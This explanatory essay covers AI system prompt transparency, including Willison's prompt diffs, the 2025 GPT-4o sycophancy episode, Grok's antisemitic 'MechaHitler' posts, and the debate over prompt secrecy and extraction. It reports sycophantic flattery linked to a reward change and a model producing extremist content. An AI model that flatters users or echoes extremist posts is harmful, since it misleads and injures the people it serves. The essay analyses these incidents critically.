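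Anthropic had also faced a lawsuit over lyrics before this one. Brittain's *Music publishers sue AI company Anthropic over song lyrics* reported that Universal Music, ABKCO and Concord sued in 2023 over at least 500 songs. Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026) reported another suit in January 2026. Anthropic had therefore been under legal pressure over lyrics for almost three years, so almost any date for a new rule would have fallen close to some stage of a dispute.

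The August lawsuit might explain why Anthropic put a longer version of the ban in the core prompt, where it applies even if web search is switched off. The lawsuit explains the rule against drawing characters and logos less well. Willison suggested that Fable may now draw well enough with code for copying to matter.

### Rules that leave only the published part

In the published Fable 5 prompt, Anthropic said that Claude could give one warning and then use a tool called end_conversation if a user mistreated it. The published Fable 5.1 prompt doesn't mention the tool. According to Luna's summary, the new passage about not apologising to rude users replaced the old procedure, and a reader of the diff would probably think so too.

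Willison asked Fable 5.1 about the tool and got a detailed description. According to that description, Claude can end a conversation if the user asks it to and confirms the request, knowing that this is permanent. Claude can also end a conversation with an abusive user as a last resort, but only after several attempts to change the subject and a clear warning. The description placed these rules in one of the unpublished blocks that follow the core prompt. If so, Anthropic kept the procedure but moved it out of public view and perhaps made it more detailed.

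Other deletions may have the same explanation. The rules on acting before asking and on tool_search, which Willison had highlighted in the Opus 4.7 prompt in April, are missing from the published prompts for Fable 5 and Opus 5. The Git history doesn't show whether Anthropic trained the models to behave this way, changed its mind, or moved the text to the tool instructions that it doesn't publish.

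### ChatGPT's sycophancy

The clearest case of a diff suggesting the wrong cause came from OpenAI. In late April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, made it praise almost anything users wrote. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI announced a first fix and said the company had launched with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects". Pliny, a well-known extractor of system prompts, had saved the prompts from before and after the fix, and Willison compared them. OpenAI had removed an instruction to "match the user's vibe" and added one to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

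The next day Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI had not confirmed that removing the phrase was part of the fix, but that he had "decided to believe" it in the absence of a denial. He later added a correction to his first post. OpenAI had said the phrase was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt much longer. The mistake was understandable, since McLaughlin had blamed the system prompt.

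OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traced the problem to training. The company had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and together they had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI edited the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model. Willison welcomed this explanation and from then on described the prompt change as a temporary fix.

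Willison's diff compared the prompt during the problem with the prompt after the fix. It could show how OpenAI was trying to stop the flattery, but to look for the cause he needed the prompt from before the update. If "match the user's vibe" was already there while ChatGPT behaved normally, the phrase alone could not explain the change. A dated history like the one he later built for Claude would have shown whether it was there. Such a history can rule out a suspected cause if the text changed at the wrong time. It can't confirm one, because companies often change the model and the prompt together, and because a new instruction can reduce a problem that the old prompt did not create.

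To measure a prompt's effect, someone has to run the same model with and without it. Anthropic did this with Opus 5 and found that the safety instructions in the app's system prompt improved its handling of harmful requests in both single messages and longer conversations, compared with using the API without a system prompt. Testing one rule would mean removing only that line, which outsiders can do through the API if they have the full prompt.

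## What does Willison want companies to publish, and what do they publish?

Companies rarely publish their full system prompts, and Willison has asked several of them to do so. He made his main requests between April and August 2025, each after he had to rely on a leak or a guess to explain a product.

### His requests

Willison made his first request on April 29, 2025, in a post on ChatGPT's sycophancy for which he had needed leaked prompts. He wrote that he wished OpenAI would publish its system prompts, as Anthropic did, so that nobody would have to extract them.

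In May, Willison also asked Anthropic to officially publish its tool descriptions alongside the core prompt, and he hoped other companies would do the same. His notes on Claude 4 had relied on leaked descriptions.

xAI already published a collection of Grok's prompts on GitHub but updated it by hand. On July 12, after a week in which the published prompts didn't explain Grok's behaviour, Willison asked xAI to update the collection automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt.

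The August request was about the API, where developers normally expect to write the system prompt themselves. Willison's date test had shown that OpenAI was sending GPT-5 at least the current date, regardless of the developer's system prompt.

In the text that Tommy Hughes extracted, OpenAI also told GPT-5 that a program might need to parse its output, and asked for fairly brief answers unless the developer or user wanted something else. If that text is genuine, a developer who finds GPT-5 terse may be seeing OpenAI's default setting rather than a habit of the model. Willison asked OpenAI to officially document the hidden prompt, not to remove it, because as an API user he wanted to know "everything that is being fed into the model".

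In 2026, Anthropic still had not done what Willison asked. In April he called the missing tool descriptions "arguably an even more important piece of documentation" than the published prompts. In September he regretted that Anthropic published nothing for Claude Code or Claude Cowork, an agent that can work in a browser, Excel and PowerPoint. After Fable 5.1 described rules for ending conversations, which its published prompt did not include, he wrote that "crucial portions" remained unpublished.

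### Chat apps and coding agents

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, grades nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and includes a check on system prompts. Based on evidence up to June 3, 2026, the index lists only Anthropic and xAI as disclosing the prompts of their deployed models. It reports no system prompt transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. An earlier edition, *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), listed the same two companies in November 2025.

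The institute's standard is stricter than Willison's. To be fully transparent, a company has to release the exact prompts it uses, keep a version history, and explain its main design decisions. Anthropic keeps a version history but publishes only part of each prompt. The institute cites Willison's May 2025 post on this point and adds that his observation still held in 2026.

The index leaves out the coding agents, where the pattern is almost the reverse:

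| Company | Chat app | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publishes core prompts and past versions, without tool descriptions | Claude Code: closed, prompts unpublished |
| OpenAI | Publishes no prompt | Codex CLI: prompts in open code |
| Google | Publishes no prompt | Gemini CLI: prompts in open code |
| xAI | Public prompt collection, last updated in late 2025 | Grok Build: prompts in open code |
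| Mistral | Publishes no prompt | Vibe: prompts in open code |

OpenAI, Google and Mistral released their agents as open-source software, and the prompts came with the code. The companies probably didn't intend to be more open about prompts in one kind of product than in the other.

That code, like Anthropic's release notes, lets Willison read prompts without extracting them from the model, and his readers can see the same text. In April 2026 he quoted an instruction from Codex for GPT-5.5 never to talk about goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the user's query. Two days later he looked up how a new Codex command, /goal, kept the agent working until it judged that it had finished or had used up its token budget. The feature seemed to consist mainly of two prompt files, which Codex adds to the conversation at the end of a turn.

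Even when a program's code is open, the prompt in it may be incomplete. The program on the user's computer sends that prompt to the company's servers, where the company can add more text, as OpenAI apparently did for GPT-5 in the API.

xAI opened the code of its agent, Grok Build, in July 2026, a day after a scandal. Users had discovered that running the program in a folder could upload the whole folder to xAI's cloud storage, and one reported losing control of SSH keys and a password database this way. Willison presumed that the company wanted to regain trust. He found the main system prompt in the code, along with another for subagents, the extra model instances that take on parts of a task. Oddly, only the subagents' prompt told the model not to reveal its contents, which anyone could now read on GitHub.

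### Is Anthropic the only one?

In April 2026 Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts for its user-facing chat systems. Taken literally, this is wrong if xAI counts as a major lab, because xAI's published collection includes prompts for the Grok chat assistant and the Grok bot on X. Willison had written about that collection in July 2025.

Willison's claim is closer to the truth if it means up-to-date prompts. In July 2025, xAI changed its public files several times within a week. In autumn 2025, its GitHub page gave September 2 as the date of the last update. In September 2026, the page of the company, by then called SpaceXAI, gave November 18, 2025. The files had therefore gone five months without an update when Willison made his claim, and almost ten months by September. The Future of Life Institute dates the last update to December 2025, which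 makes little difference.

Either xAI hardly changed Grok's prompts after November 2025 or it stopped publishing the changes. The dates don't show which, but so few changes would be surprising after so many edits in one week of July. The institute's list also suggests that xAI stopped publishing them, because the institute was assessing Grok 4.1 but the newest chat model it named in the collection was Grok 4. The institute's description of xAI as "regularly" releasing the full text of its prompts therefore seems too generous.

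### Grok in July 2025

xAI began publishing prompts after a failure. On May 14, 2025, Grok started making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. The Decoder (2025) reported that the company blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt, as it had for an incident in February, and that it then posted the prompts on GitHub. Igor Babuschkin of xAI had also written, in a post he later deleted, that the company deliberately left its prompts unprotected because users should be able to see what it asked Grok to do.

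In July the Grok bot on X began posting antisemitic messages and calling itself "MechaHitler". This was a good test of the policy, since outsiders could now look for the cause in the published prompt. On July 10 Willison's best guess at the cause was two instructions: to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, provided they were well substantiated.

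xAI may have suspected the second instruction too. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, reproduce several of the company's edits, and they show that xAI deleted it on July 9. On July 12, though, xAI added a similar line, allowing Grok to be politically incorrect if it could support what it said. The company would hardly have done that if it still thought the old line was to blame.

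By then xAI had another explanation. In a statement reproduced on the Dutch-language page *Groks instructies*, it said the root cause was a change to code "upstream" of the bot. It said that for 16 hours, outdated code had made Grok susceptible to existing posts on X, including extremist ones. The instructions that xAI blamed included one telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison noted that this text appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts.

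Willison had guessed wrong, and he could not have found the right answer in the public files. They contained a plausible cause and no sign that Grok was receiving other instructions, so publishing them made his explanation look better supported than it was.

The automatic updates he then asked for probably would not have prevented this. They would have kept the public copy of the main prompt current, but the text that xAI blamed came from a separate piece of old code. To catch it, xAI would have had to record and publish all the text that reached the model, much as claude-trace records what Claude Code sends.

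Ian Bicking, a programmer, thought it "very credulous" to blame a system prompt update, since nobody could push other models into racism and Nazism with a small change to the prompt. He argued that even if the change had set off the behaviour, xAI must have been more lax than other companies about the safety of the model itself. Willison called the point astute and added it to his post.

xAI's statement that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model" doesn't answer Bicking. The change in the code can explain why the posts started when they did, but a better-trained model might have received the same instructions and refused to write such things. Bicking, for his part, offered no test of his claim about other models. Someone could check it by giving several models the same instructions and the same posts from X, for which they would need the full text that Grok received.

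Disclosure worked better for a second problem that month, Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's opinions. Willison reported one search in which Grok looked on X for Musk's posts mentioning Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza. According to xAI, the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and then looked for its maker's. If so, Grok didn't need an instruction to consult Musk, and reading the prompt would not have revealed the cause.

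But xAI published the wording of its fix, the rule about independent analysis, together with its explanation. It also published a second fix, an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's own identity. Users had asked Grok for its surname, and Grok, which has none, had searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. Willison linked to both edits and could see that xAI later strengthened the second by adding the words "even when asked". Anyone with access to Grok 4 could then ask the same questions to check whether the fixes had worked.

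### Arguments for keeping prompts private

Neumann and colleagues write that secrecy can serve several legitimate purposes, such as making prompt injection harder, protecting a company's methods, and stopping users from finding and getting around safety rules. They don't attribute these reasons to particular companies, but they cite material from a Microsoft workshop that recommends having a model decline to reveal its instructions because they are "confidential and permanent". That wording states a policy more than a reason for secrecy.

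The usual reply to the security argument is that prompts leak anyway. Context Awesome's directory page *system_prompts_leaks* describes a GitHub collection with about 70,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. It lists prompts for ChatGPT with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok. Without an official copy, researchers and users who want to rely on these texts lose more than attackers do, because an attacker only needs an attack based on the text to work, whether or not the text is accurate.

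OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used software security guidance, also tells developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, and to keep passwords and keys out of it. Its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications includes system prompt leakage. This advice weakens the security case for hiding a prompt, although a company can follow it and still keep the text private for commercial reasons.

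The commercial worry has some basis, because rivals do copy open material. Willison found that Grok Build included tools ported from OpenAI's Codex and from OpenCode, another open-source agent, apparently in line with their licences. The tools were code, not prompts, but a competitor could learn from a published prompt in the same way. It could also learn from a leaked one. OpenAI and Google evidently accept the risk for their coding agents.

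A more practical difficulty is that prompts change often. A company can edit one in minutes, and an outdated public copy may be worse than none if people rely on it, as the Grok case suggests. Anthropic deals with this by dating each version. Its record also lets outsiders notice policy changes. Neumann and colleagues used it to show that within months Anthropic went from allowing some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic content of that kind. Without the record, a novelist whose request Claude suddenly refused could not have known whether the rule or the model had changed.

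Neumann and colleagues also surveyed 109 people, of whom 89% wanted some transparency about system prompts, even though 73% thought security risks were a valid concern and 57% thought the same of misuse. But only 27% wanted to see the full prompt, and 23% preferred a summary. Most participants (78%) used AI at least several times a week, and people who use it less may care less about transparency.

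The survey therefore supports disclosure in general more strongly than it supports Willison's demand for the complete text. But publishing the complete text can also serve readers who don't want 3,000 words of instructions, because anyone can summarise it and readers can check the summary against the original.

### Disclosure rules

The main US and EU rules on the subject don't require companies to show their prompts to the public. President Trump's order of July 23, 2025 on "woke AI" applies to language models that federal agencies buy. A vendor can meet the order's requirement for transparency about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents (Federal Register, 2025). The Office of Management and Budget's guidance for agencies, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), doesn't include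 system prompts in the minimum they must request, but an agency may ask for them if it decides it needs more information. The guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it. In the EU, a voluntary code of practice asks companies to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including the system prompt. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed the code, and xAI has signed its chapter on safety and security.
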